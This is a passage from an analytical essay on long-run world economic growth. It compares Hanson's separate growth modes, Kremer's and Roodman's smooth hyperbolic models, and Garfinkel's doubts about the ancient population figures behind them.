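Hanson also placed the three modes after an older one, the growth of animal brains, which is why animal brains are on his 2008 list. He reasoned that an economy of humanlike creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. After animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million years. Together, these rates imply that the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all.

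Hanson says that brain volume and world product are not directly comparable, but he uses the brain figures anyway when he looks for a pattern, because three human eras give him only two jumps to compare. Hunting's doubling time is about 150 times shorter than that of brain volume, farming's is nearly 250 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's is about 145 times shorter than farming's. The similarity is striking if you accept the first ratio, but it rests on only three numbers.

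### The next mode

If the next jump is the same size as one of those three, the economy will go from doubling every 6.3 years to doubling every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the precision depends on the 6.3-year figure, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. With a doubling time of 20 years for industry, which is closer to what statisticians have recorded, the same method gives between 4 and 23 weeks. The plain sum gives from about 18 days to 4 years.

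The end of the industrial era is harder to date. Hanson assumed that an era ends after output has grown by about as much as it did in earlier eras. By this rule and the CES fit, the industrial era should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Both years had already passed when he published them, so industry had outlasted its predecessors on that measure. Using the brain era as the guide moved the date to 2072. Counting the growth of each era's own term gave 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the plain sum gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

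His estimates varied as widely in his other writing. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) expected a shift to fast growth in about a century and a half. That essay used a different mechanism, with only two modes, a slow one in which people's impatience limits investment and a fast one in which the only limit is the world's wealth. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) announced the sequence of modes and said a faster one might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

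Hanson illustrated such a transition with an example that had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and first became noticeable in 2041. In that year growth would be 6 per cent above its previous rate (an economy growing at 5 per cent would grow at 5.3). A year earlier the difference would have been under 0.4 per cent, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

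Hanson did not expect this to go on for long. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years and lasted twenty doublings would end after forty years, and he thought fundamental physical limits would stop growth within a few decades at most. He suggested that computers that replace most human labour might cause such a mode.

Hanson became less confident that a new growth mode would arrive, but he predicted faster growth if it did. In May he thought that the world would "likely" see a dramatic change within a century. The later wording, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, says only that it "could". The May abstract has a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years", while the abstract of December 2000 says that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In a blog post some years later, he returned to a doubling time of about a month.

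### How the model has done

Hanson ran one test himself, refitting both models using only data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth in the twentieth century. World product in his series had grown by a factor of 37. The plain sum predicted 35. The CES model predicted 22, because with the shorter data it put industry's takeover around 2060 instead of 2020. It still gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the model was better at predicting growth rates than timing. The test slightly favors both models, since he had chosen their form after seeing the whole record.

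The years since 2000 are a fairer test. In the CES model, industry takes over so slowly that growth in 2020 should have been only about 5.5 per cent a year, halfway between the old rate and the new one. The model therefore does not imply that output should already be doubling every 6.3 years. It predicts that output would grow by a factor of about 2.7 from 2000 to 2019, while the plain sum predicts about 2.4. In Roodman's figures, output doubled over that period.

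Growth was therefore slower than either model implies, and the model Hanson preferred did worse, as it had in his own test from 1900. Some of the gap may come from different data series. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Roodman's essay, puts growth since 1900 at about 3 per cent a year, which would multiply output by 19 in a century, about half the increase in the series Hanson used. But a lower estimate of past growth makes the 6.3-year figure look worse. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the modern slowdown in growth counts against a smoothly accelerating economy, but that Hanson's curves do not predict it either.

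Hanson's models could hardly show a change to slower growth. In a sum of exponentials, the faster terms always gain on the slower ones, so the total growth rate can rise or level off but never fall. The CES form can describe a change to slower growth only if *a* is negative, and both of Hanson's fitted values are positive. This weakens his argument that another speed-up is more likely than not because every change of mode so far was to a much faster one. His models can fit only accelerations, so they treat a long slowdown, such as the centuries after a plague or the fall of an empire, as error.

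### Objections to the form

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that the sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. Each term depends only on the date. Taken literally, the model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, already existed two million years ago, and that each needed only time to grow large enough to measure.

The plain sum gives odd results when run backwards. Industry's term halves every 15 years, falls below the subsistence of one person some time in the fifteenth century, and by 10,000 BCE is a fraction of a person with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. Nobody, including Hanson, believes that this quantity existed. He explains that industry could not begin until the economy reached a minimum scale, but his equations don't include that condition. If they did, growth would depend on the state of the economy instead of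 the calendar, as Roodman asks. Roodman has seen no simple theory of that kind that produces growth in separate episodes, though he finds it quite plausible that growth did happen that way.

I think of this as a serious gap in the theory but not much of a reason to reject the count.

A curve can show when growth sped up without explaining why, just as people knew that the tides followed the moon long before they had a theory of gravity.

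Roodman also pointed out that Hanson stops his own extrapolation early. If it continued, output would become infinite in finite time, just as it does on a hyperbola. If the next mode has a doubling time of two weeks and lasts for nine doublings, about as many as the hunting era, it ends after 18 weeks. If each later mode is 150 times faster than the one before and also lasts for nine doublings, output doubles every two and a quarter hours in the first of them, which lasts less than a day, and every 54 seconds in the second. All the remaining modes fit into a few months. Hanson sensibly expects physical limits to prevent this, but defenders of the hyperbola can say the same.

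Christiano's main complaint was that Hanson's models have too many parameters, the numbers a modeller can adjust to make a curve fit. Both models have eight. The plain sum has a size and a growth rate for each of four terms, and the CES form has the same for three terms, plus two values of *a*. A hyperbola has two or three. The extra parameters should bring Hanson's curves closer to the data whether or not history had separate eras, so the gap between errors of 1.7 and 10 per cent is weaker evidence for eras than it looks. Christiano thinks people take the eras seriously mainly because they already have an intuition that farming and industry were sudden changes.

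The remaining errors are also a problem. Hanson noticed that they came mostly from swings lasting between 500 and 1,500 years. Roodman points out that, for such models in general, the usual measures of fit assume each error is unrelated to the last. Errors that stay on the same side of the curve for centuries violate that assumption, so the 54 data points carry much less information than 54 independent measurements would. Hanson's paper has no explicit model of the errors, so we can't calculate from it how much more likely the data are under his curve than under a rival.

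Christiano was more sympathetic on farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they produce, and only the second part keeps growing, then growth should change noticeably once produced food becomes a large share. That gives a physical reason for adding two terms together, and it fits Hanson's remark that farming populations had grown exponentially for several thousand years before they became the majority. Christiano knew of no equally convincing story for a sudden change at the Industrial Revolution, or rather, he thought there were too many. He also objected that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, a criticism that applies to eras with abrupt joins. Hanson's CES form fits those centuries much better, but it needs a parameter to make the join gradual.

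Even someone who accepts the modes learns little about when the next one will come. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason to expect a pattern in the timing or speed of the sequence, though it considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if a pattern exists. A participant in the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* similarly called the information about gaps between transitions extremely sparse.

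In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the next exponential were too fast, too slow or not an exponential at all. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

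## The view that growth speeds up smoothly with scale

In Hanson's curves, growth depends on the date. In the main rival view, it depends on the size of the economy, and can be explained by a single feedback loop that has run for as long as people have made tools. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Each round leaves more people to have ideas, so growth speeds up without any new process starting when farming or industry began.

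### From people to ideas and back

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived hyperbolic growth from this loop with three assumptions. The first is about production. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and the amount of land is fixed,

output = *A* × *p*^*α*

The exponent *α* is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Kremer suggests two-thirds as a reasonable value.

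The second assumption is a subsistence economy, like the valley with the new plough. With *α* at two-thirds, a doubling of technology lets the population grow eightfold before output per person falls back to its old level, so population grows three times as fast as technology. In general, population grows 1 ÷ (1 − *α*) times as fast.

The third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, and designing a plough for a continent costs no more than designing one for a village. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

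growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

Here *g* is the research productivity of one person. Putting the three together gives

growth rate of *p* = *g* ÷ (1 − *α*) × *p*

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is Roodman's equation with *B* at 1.

The third assumption sets *φ*, the exponent on existing ideas, at 1, the value that Jones called arbitrary. Kremer checked what happens without it and found that the growth rate of population is then proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 − (1 − *α*)(1 − *φ*). With *α* at two-thirds, the power is two-thirds even if *φ* is 0, meaning that past ideas don't help with new ones, and it stays positive for any *φ* above −2. This differs greatly from the loops with constant research effort, which faded whenever *φ* was below 1. Here, every 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually brings 3 per cent more people to work on the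 next one, and that can outweigh steep diminishing returns.

In a model that also includes capital and education, Roodman finds that output is explosive for any *φ* above about −8. His own calculation from American research data since 1930 gives roughly −2.

A model could leave people out and let technology speed up its own improvement. Kremer shows that a *φ* of about 4 would fit most of the population record equally well. But with that value, a doubling of technology would make it improve eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its rate of improvement did not rise by anything close to that much.

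### The population record

Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He found that annual growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. A straight line through zero accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth between periods. Using only the data after 200 BCE hardly changed the slope.

The table compares some of his growth rates with what exact proportionality would give.

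| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth at 0.524% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line matches the data well from 1500 to 1960. Around 4000 BCE, however, population was growing almost 19 times as fast as the line implies. This error hardly affects the 92 per cent because, at 0.065 percentage points, it is tiny beside modern growth rates. Someone who believes in a separate farming era would expect such a jump in growth long before population was large enough to explain it. Kremer noticed signs of faster growth before 200 BCE and suggested that it happened because people were settling new land and still evolving biologically,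 or by chance.

He also answered those who distrust the estimates by arguing that random errors should hide the pattern, not create it. If a scholar undercounts the population at one date, growth over the next period looks too fast, so low population appears to go with high growth. Errors that mostly run in one direction would be a bigger problem, and Garfinkel doubts that the early figures can support the test at all.

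### Lands cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares places. When the ice sheets melted after about 10,000 BCE, the sea covered the land bridges that had joined the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island to other inhabited land. People there then had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions until European ships arrived around 1500 or later. If these places began with similar tools and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

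By 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five places, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If land area had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

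Kremer then used his equation to calculate population densities, choosing research productivity so that the Old World came out right.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation predicts growth so slow that neither Australia's population nor Tasmania's changes much in 11,500 years, which explains why Australia, with more than 100 times the land, was no more densely populated. But the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density, and matching the Old World requires a growth rate per billion people about six times the one found in the population record.

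The ranking is the more convincing evidence, but it covers only five places. Larger land masses also have more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors didn't matter. Still, the loss of bone tools makes good sense if a few thousand people are too few to preserve every skill, and it is hard to explain if technology simply improves with time.

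### Adding chance

Kremer's equation traces a single path, but real populations suffer disasters. China had 115 million people in 1200 and 86 million in 1300, after the Mongol conquests. Roodman built a model in which such shocks change everything that follows. For total output *Y*,

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks of size *σ* × *Y*^(*B*/2)

The first term is the loop, and the second, *δ*, is a constant yearly gain or loss, for example from forgotten knowledge. The shocks arrive continuously and add up like the steps of a random walk. A century of bad shocks leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so two worlds with identical rules can reach the same stage thousands of years apart.

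Roodman chose the values of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ* that make the recorded output figures most probable. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with only one figure per decade after 1950, he estimated *B* at 0.55 (standard error 0.05). An economy twice as large therefore grows about 46 per cent faster. He then ran the model forward from 2019. Output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated histories, and eventually in practically all of them. Three other choices of dates and data moved the median year to 2041, 2060 and 2073.

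One of those other choices, a series that starts a million years ago, implies that output then had only about a 2 per cent chance of ever taking off. Either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out something important. Roodman prefers the shorter series partly because the arrival of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, may have changed how ideas spread.

He reads the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that matters more as growth speeds up, and he suggests three candidates. Investment and invention take time, whereas the equations let every gain feed back instantly. People would also change how much they consume and invest as growth took off. Finally, the economy needs energy and materials, and when he let economic activity use up natural resources in a simulation, output shot up and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be much less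 stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that a boom and a collapse are both possible.

The predicted date of 2047 is even less reliable than the prediction that output will become infinite. Roodman's estimates imply growth of about 7 per cent a year at the 2019 level of output, but his figures show about 3.5 per cent a year over the previous nine years. The model in effect assumes that growth will immediately rise to the higher rate. If growth instead started at 3.5 per cent and then rose with output as *B* implies, output would become infinite around 2071. The predicted date also moves later as data are added. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019.

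### Farming and industry as ripples

On this view, one curve describes growth through both the farming and industrial revolutions. Roodman plots output since 10,000 BCE against the number of years remaining until 2050, on a graph where each tenfold increase takes up the same space on either axis. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2050 is a straight line on this graph. Output stays close to the line throughout, and the two revolutions appear as what he calls "gentle undulations".

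However, the curve fits less closely than it appears to on the graph. The graph covers a 46,000-fold increase, so a figure three times too high is only a tenth of the graph's height away from the line. Roodman also ran a stricter check, fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its prediction with the next figure. Output was repeatedly higher than predicted during the first century of industrialisation, and has been repeatedly lower since 1960. Hanson's curves also miss in the same direction for long periods. The check can't show much about farming, because there are too few early figures to fit the model reliably for dates before about 1500.

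Roodman's statistical tests reject a single constant growth rate for the whole period. But Hanson also rejects a single rate, and the tests don't compare Roodman's smooth curve with a series of separate rates. *A note on historical economic growth* allows for a mixture, with some periods of smooth acceleration and others closer to Hanson's modes.

Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a speculative blog post based on a conversation with Christiano, offers a different account of what changed with industry. It suggests that total output stayed on its earlier course, but the way it was used changed. Extra output had previously led to a larger population, but eventually output began to grow faster than the population could, and the surplus raised incomes.

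Taken literally, this puts the change too early. World population was growing by only about 0.3 per cent a year in 1700, far below any biological limit, since it later reached 2 per cent. Kremer's better explanation is that population takes time to respond to income, and faster population growth requires higher incomes. As technology speeds up, incomes must therefore rise gradually even while population growth is still accelerating. This explanation doesn't require a sudden escape from subsistence.

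British history fits the smooth curve less well than world history does. Slate Star Codex acknowledges that plagues kept British growth from following a hyperbola until about 1650, and that falling birth rates ended the pattern in the later nineteenth century. Britain, where industry began, therefore followed the curve for only about two centuries.

### New tools from old ones

Kremer's loop treats technology as a single stock. Another version of the view counts individual tools, which brings it closer to Hanson's aid cycles. The economist Brian Arthur has argued that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman gave the name "adjacent possible" to everything one such step away from what people already have. Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others turned the idea into an equation and used it to describe the growth of population and output.

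Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, connect this equation to hyperbolic growth. If there are *M* tools now, then

tools at the next step = (1 − *μ*) × *M* + *a*₁ × *M* + *a*₂ × (number of pairs) + *a*₃ × (number of triples) + …

People lose a share *μ* of their tools at each step. Each *a* is the chance that a combination of a given size yields a new tool, and it is normally smaller for larger combinations. The *a*₁ term covers new tools made by modifying a single old one.

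Combining tools only in pairs is enough to produce hyperbolic growth. Suppose people start with 10 tools, lose none, and have a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of turning any given pair into a new tool. If *M* is the number of tools, there are roughly *M*² ÷ 2 pairs, so *M* grows by about *M*² ÷ 2,000 per step. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *M*, as in Kremer's equation. The table compares the resulting smooth curve with an exact count of pairs, updated once per step.

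| Step | Smooth curve | Exact pairs, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 |
| 180 | 100 | 62 |
| 200 | infinite | 150 |

The step-by-step version never becomes infinite because each step builds on a finite result from the step before, just as files are made with last year's chisels. Bellina and colleagues make this point about all such models, and it is a good reason not to take the exact date of an infinity seriously. The stepwise count still passes 1,000 at around step 214 and reaches the millions about five steps later.

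Patents give this view mixed support. Patent offices sort inventions by technology codes, which can stand in for the ingredients. In the American records that Bellina and colleagues plot, the number of different codes rose along a roughly straight line until 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially. That is plausible if inventors combine ingredients, since each new ingredient can be combined with all the old ones. But the growth rate of patents did not rise, and it was higher before about 1860 than afterwards. One explanation is that very few new combinations become ingredients themselves, which would weaken the feedback needed for growth to speed up.

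The equation gives a worthless combination the same weight as the steam engine, and the number of tools isn't a measure of output. It also assumes that trying combinations takes no effort. A thousand tools make 499,500 pairs, and somebody has to test them. If a fixed number of inventors can test only a fixed number of pairs each year, and the same share of tests succeeds, the number of tools grows linearly however many pairs are waiting. For growth to accelerate, the number of inventors must grow too, which leads back to Kremer's loop.

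The equation includes a term for lost skills, *μ*, but Bellina and colleagues set it to zero. If people instead forget 1 per cent of their tools at each step in the example above, a group with 10 tools loses 0.1 of a tool per step on average and gains only about 0.05, so its stock shrinks. A group with 30 loses 0.3 and gains 0.45, so its stock grows. The tipping point is 20 tools. Roodman's model of several inputs has a similar tipping point. In one pair of simulations, lowering the starting stocks of technology, capital and education by a third of 1 per cent turned an economy that would have exploded into one that sank into permanent poverty. Tasmania may have been below such a tipping point. Kremer thinks this possibility matters for small, isolated groups but much less for the world as a whole.

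### Why the acceleration stopped

The most obvious objection is that growth is no longer speeding up. The curve of von Foerster and his colleagues, which becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, closely fitted population from 1 CE to 1958. It gives 3.2 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, but nearly 30 billion for 2019, when there were 7.6 billion. In Roodman's figures, world output grew by 4.9 per cent a year in the 1960s, 3.0 per cent in the 1980s and 3.5 per cent in the 2010s.

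People broke the loop by having fewer children. Women worldwide had an average of about five in the early 1950s and half as many by the late 2010s. Kremer writes that at higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable, education matters more, and families get smaller. In his full model this is bound to happen, because technology keeps speeding up as population grows, but population growth has a maximum. Once technology grows faster than population can, incomes rise past the level at which people have the most children, and population growth falls. The full model can then settle into steady growth, unlike his simplified equation, which reaches infinity.

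So defenders can say that one link broke and the rest of the loop still works. Slate Star Codex puts the break at 1960. After that, extra output went into machines more than people, and tractors can produce food but can't invent anything. More money still sends some extra people to university, but it no longer multiplies the number of researchers as it did when it fed a growing population. The loop could close again if someone found another way to turn output into researchers, and Slate Star Codex suggests AI as a candidate.

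The fall in births can be observed independently of the theory, but it explains less than it seems to. The world had two and a half times as many people in 2019 as in 1960, so in Kremer's simplest equation, technology should have been improving two and a half times as fast. But growth in output per person fell from about 3.0 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 2.4 per cent in the 2010s.

The defence works better with *φ* below 1, because slower population growth then eventually slows technology too. But a *φ* below 1 also means that progress would gradually slow down if the number of researchers ever stopped growing, whereas in Slate Star Codex's account it would continue at a constant rate.

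Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, sees the slowdown as permanent. He fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones, one from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA and the other from the beginning of life to the information revolution. The curves reach infinity in 2029 and 2027, respectively. He interprets these dates as the point after which change slows, and he treats the similar date for population as a sign of one general law.

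The milestone lists are weak evidence because their compilers know far more about recent events and can divide them more finely. Bellina and colleagues also object to treating population growth and the milestone pattern as the same process. The number of people follows the hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate at which they occur does, and their total number rises much more slowly.

### Growth figures that would count against it

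A few slow years are weak evidence against Roodman's model, because it allows for large shocks. His estimates imply that, at 2019's level of output, growth in a typical year could be 10 percentage points above or below the average. The world economy's growth has varied far less than that since 1950.

The model could still fail if world output keeps growing at 3.5 per cent a year, the rate of the 2010s. A rough calculation from Roodman's central estimates gives about a 1-in-5 chance of growth that slow or slower over the seven years after 2019, about 1 in 25 over twenty years, and about 1 in 100 over thirty years. Uncertainty about the estimates themselves would raise these chances somewhat. Growth still near 3.5 per cent by the late 2030s would therefore be strong evidence that the old curve no longer describes the world economy. Refitting the model every decade and accepting a later date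 each time would hide that failure.

Defenders who think the loop broke around 1960 already accept that growth stopped following the curve, so slow growth wouldn't count against their view. Their claim could be tested if people found a way to turn extra output into many more effective researchers. Growth should then begin to rise with the size of the economy again. With *B* at 0.55, growth of 3.5 per cent would become about 5 per cent after one doubling of output and 7.5 per cent after two. If research effort grew in step with output through two doublings and growth stayed where it was, the loop would be much weaker than Kremer and Roodman think.

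## The view that only industry clearly changed the growth rate

Hanson and Roodman disagree about the shape of growth, but both think growth had sped up long before industry. Garfinkel doubts that anyone can show this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he tests Kremer's claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He is sure that the growth rate rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. He thinks a single change in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well.

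This claim is weaker than saying that growth never rose before industry. Garfinkel thinks the early figures are too poor to tell whether it did. If growth was not hyperbolic, his best guess is that it was irregular within each era, with a rough limit on how fast that kind of economy could grow.

Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to the standard population figures, stopping at 1700. The exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0 (steady exponential growth) and excludes 1 (Kremer's value). When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent rose above 0, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Roodman objected that the essay often tested for an exponent of 1, when any exponent above 0 produces an infinity. Garfinkel accepted this, but he puts little weight on the regression because he has little trust in the data.

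### Where the ancient figures come from

Most of the early population figures in this debate trace back to McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Their graphs for individual countries begin in 400 BCE. For 10,000 BCE, they multiplied area by density, starting with *Homo erectus*, an early human species. They gave it a range of 68 million square kilometres and assumed that a quarter of this was habitable, with one person per 10 square kilometres, which gives 1.7 million people. They chose this low density because gorillas live ten times more densely, and they reasoned that a meat-eater must be much rarer than a leaf-eater. They found some support for this in population densities in Aboriginal Australia. Later migrations into the far north, Australia and the Americas roughly doubled the territory, so they put the population in 10,000 BCE at about 4 million.

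They cover world population growth from 5000 to 500 BCE in one paragraph. Population rose by nearly 50 per cent in the first millennium and by about 100 per cent in each of the next three, then doubled again in the 500 years after 1000 BCE. Kremer converts that paragraph into populations of 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million for these dates. Five of the growth rates in his test of the hyperbola therefore come from a few sentences of informed guesswork.

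McEvedy and Jones put world population in 1 CE at 170 million, although the five other authorities they discuss gave between 256 million and 300 million or more. Their main reason was their study of the Roman world, but they also argued that 170 million fits better on the "exponentially rising curve" that, they wrote, everyone agrees best describes population growth. Anyone who uses this figure to find out what kind of curve population followed is therefore partly getting back what McEvedy and Jones assumed. Kremer argued that random errors would blur a pattern instead of creating one, but that defence doesn't apply to an estimate chosen partly because it fits a pattern.

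Comparing several datasets helps less than it might seem to, because their agreement comes mostly from relying on the same book, by McEvedy and Jones. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, found that most compilers make small changes to earlier estimates, which were themselves adapted from still earlier ones. HYDE, a widely used database, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones except for recent decades and some regional additions. Maddison drew heavily on the book for the years before 1500. Hanson (2000) used McEvedy and Jones's figures back to 10,000 BCE, by way of Kremer and De Long.

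Mixing sources can also introduce errors. One chart of world population showed a jump around 500 BCE, and several bloggers, including Hanson, asked what had caused it. *World population 500BC* (Collins, 2011) found that the chart took every point between 5000 BCE and 700 CE from McEvedy and Jones except the one for 400 BCE, which came from another author. The jump came from combining the two sets of guesses.

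Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the pre-1500 figures for most countries little more than guesses. He adds that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their opinion of its economy. This is a problem for anyone who uses their population figures to infer how the economy grew.

### How much depends on 1 CE

The supposed acceleration within the farming era depends on comparing growth before and after 1 CE. The table keeps the population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, and changes only the 1 CE figure. The first row divides McEvedy and Jones's estimate for that year by 1.5, and the third row multiplies it by 1.5.

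| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Growth speeds up by nearly two-thirds after 1 CE with the *Atlas* figure of 170 million, but slows down with 255 million. The rates before and after 1 CE are equal at about 231 million, which is only 36 per cent above the *Atlas* figure and below all five rival estimates.

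An error in the population estimate for 1 CE hardly affects the earlier growth rate, because it is spread over 10,000 years. It affects the later rate almost seven times as much, because that period is only 1,500 years long. Errors in the estimate for 10,000 BCE matter less. If there were 10 million people then instead of 4 million, growth before 1 CE would fall from 0.037 to 0.028 per cent a year.

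Even McEvedy and Jones's numbers don't show growth rising steadily. From 5000 BCE to 1 CE, population grew by about 0.07 per cent a year, slightly faster than in the next fifteen centuries. The second row looks like acceleration because, in their estimates, population hardly grew from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. A sudden rise in the growth rate at the start of farming would produce that pattern as easily as a gradual one.

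### What Christiano accepted and what he didn't

Christiano conceded most of this. He gave the factor of 1.5 himself and thought the real errors could easily be much larger. He had seen growth after 1 CE as good evidence of acceleration because growth compounds. If population had multiplied by five between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, which nobody believes. But if it only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same rate gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible.

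He did not change his mind about the shape of growth. In his view, if the data for the farming era are bad, people should return to what they believed before seeing them, and he already thought smooth acceleration was simpler than separate eras. He also divides history into three parts of roughly equal weight, which are before 10,000 BCE, from then to 1500, and after 1500. Garfinkel's criticism discredits the data for the middle part, but growth still clearly rose over the whole span and after 1500. Discarding the middle part also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against the smooth curve, since growth in that period was slower than the curve would suggest.

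Garfinkel replied that the years after 1500 don't show which of the two views is right, because growth rises then under both a smooth curve and a change of pace lasting a few centuries. The period also began unusually, with population surging as ships carried maize and potatoes from the Americas to the rest of the world. The data are still rough, too. As late as the 1970s, he recalls, estimates of China's population at that time differed by up to 15 per cent.

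He leans towards a single change of pace mainly for reasons unrelated to world totals. Most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution that way. It began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. Growth rates today also differ enormously between countries for reasons other than size, which suggests that barriers other than a small population can hold growth down for a long time.

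Christiano thought that the many differences between farming and industrial economies made a sudden change less likely, because separate causes changing at different times would average out to a gradual one. Garfinkel replied that the causes affected one another and changed within a few centuries. Their disagreement depends on what happened in those centuries, which can't be determined from population figures.

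Garfinkel and Christiano both think that the data for 1 to 1500 CE are very poor and that growth rose sharply afterwards. Neither thinks that Garfinkel's criticism rules out another acceleration. Garfinkel says that someone convinced of two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50 per cent. Christiano agreed that zero growth before farming, rather than just slow growth, would undermine the smooth view.

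### Early humans

The oldest stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and stone tools changed very little for most of the time since. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin, Kenya* (David Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes tools from three periods between 2.75 and 2.44 million years ago, found at Namorotukunan in northern Kenya. Toolmakers there struck sharp flakes from stones in much the same way for some 300,000 years, through large changes in climate.

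Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, tried to date when people began to build on inherited techniques. They counted the distinct steps in making each kind of tool. They also used the tools of other primates and modern stone-working experiments to estimate how many steps an animal or person could manage without inherited techniques. Tools older than 1.8 million years took two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years the number reached seven, still close to what one individual might work out alone. From about 600,000 years ago it rose as high as 18.

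Their counts depend on what survives. Wood and hide rot, so people with elaborate wooden tools and simple stone ones would seem less advanced than they were. Archaeologists have also found many more recent sites than old ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool. Still, other evidence from the same period fits the date. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Rob Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports heated clay, cracked handaxes and fragments of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck, from a site in eastern England about 400,000 years old.

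This period even has a plausible aid cycle. At Boxgrove in southern England, about 480,000 years ago, people finished handaxes with hammers made of antler and bone, which take off thinner flakes than a stone hammer does. One would use a sharp stone edge to trim an antler into a hammer. The two tools could therefore improve each other, as the file and chisel did, and the improvement seems to have stopped just as quickly, since handaxes stayed recognisably the same for hundreds of thousands of years.

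None of this evidence gives a growth rate for the economy, because a tool made in 18 steps does not feed twice as many people as one made in nine. Estimating that rate requires population data, and the only direct evidence of population in such early times is genetic.

Geneticists estimate *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of leaving children, that would have as much genetic variety as the real one. It can be far smaller than the number of people alive. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay pointed out that the two can also move in opposite directions. If a tribe with better technology wipes out and replaces another, total population may rise quickly while effective size falls, because much genetic variety has disappeared. Garfinkel had hoped that growth in one might roughly track growth in the other, but after this comment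 he thought it probably didn't.

Hanson's doubling time for the hunting era is questionable because his starting figure of 10,000 people is a genetic estimate, while his end figure of 4 million is meant to count everybody. If 100,000 people were alive at the start, the doubling time rises from 250,000 years to about 375,000. If McEvedy and Jones were right that there were 1.7 million, it rises to 1.6 million years. They also attribute almost all of the growth to people spreading into new land, mostly in the last 100,000 years.

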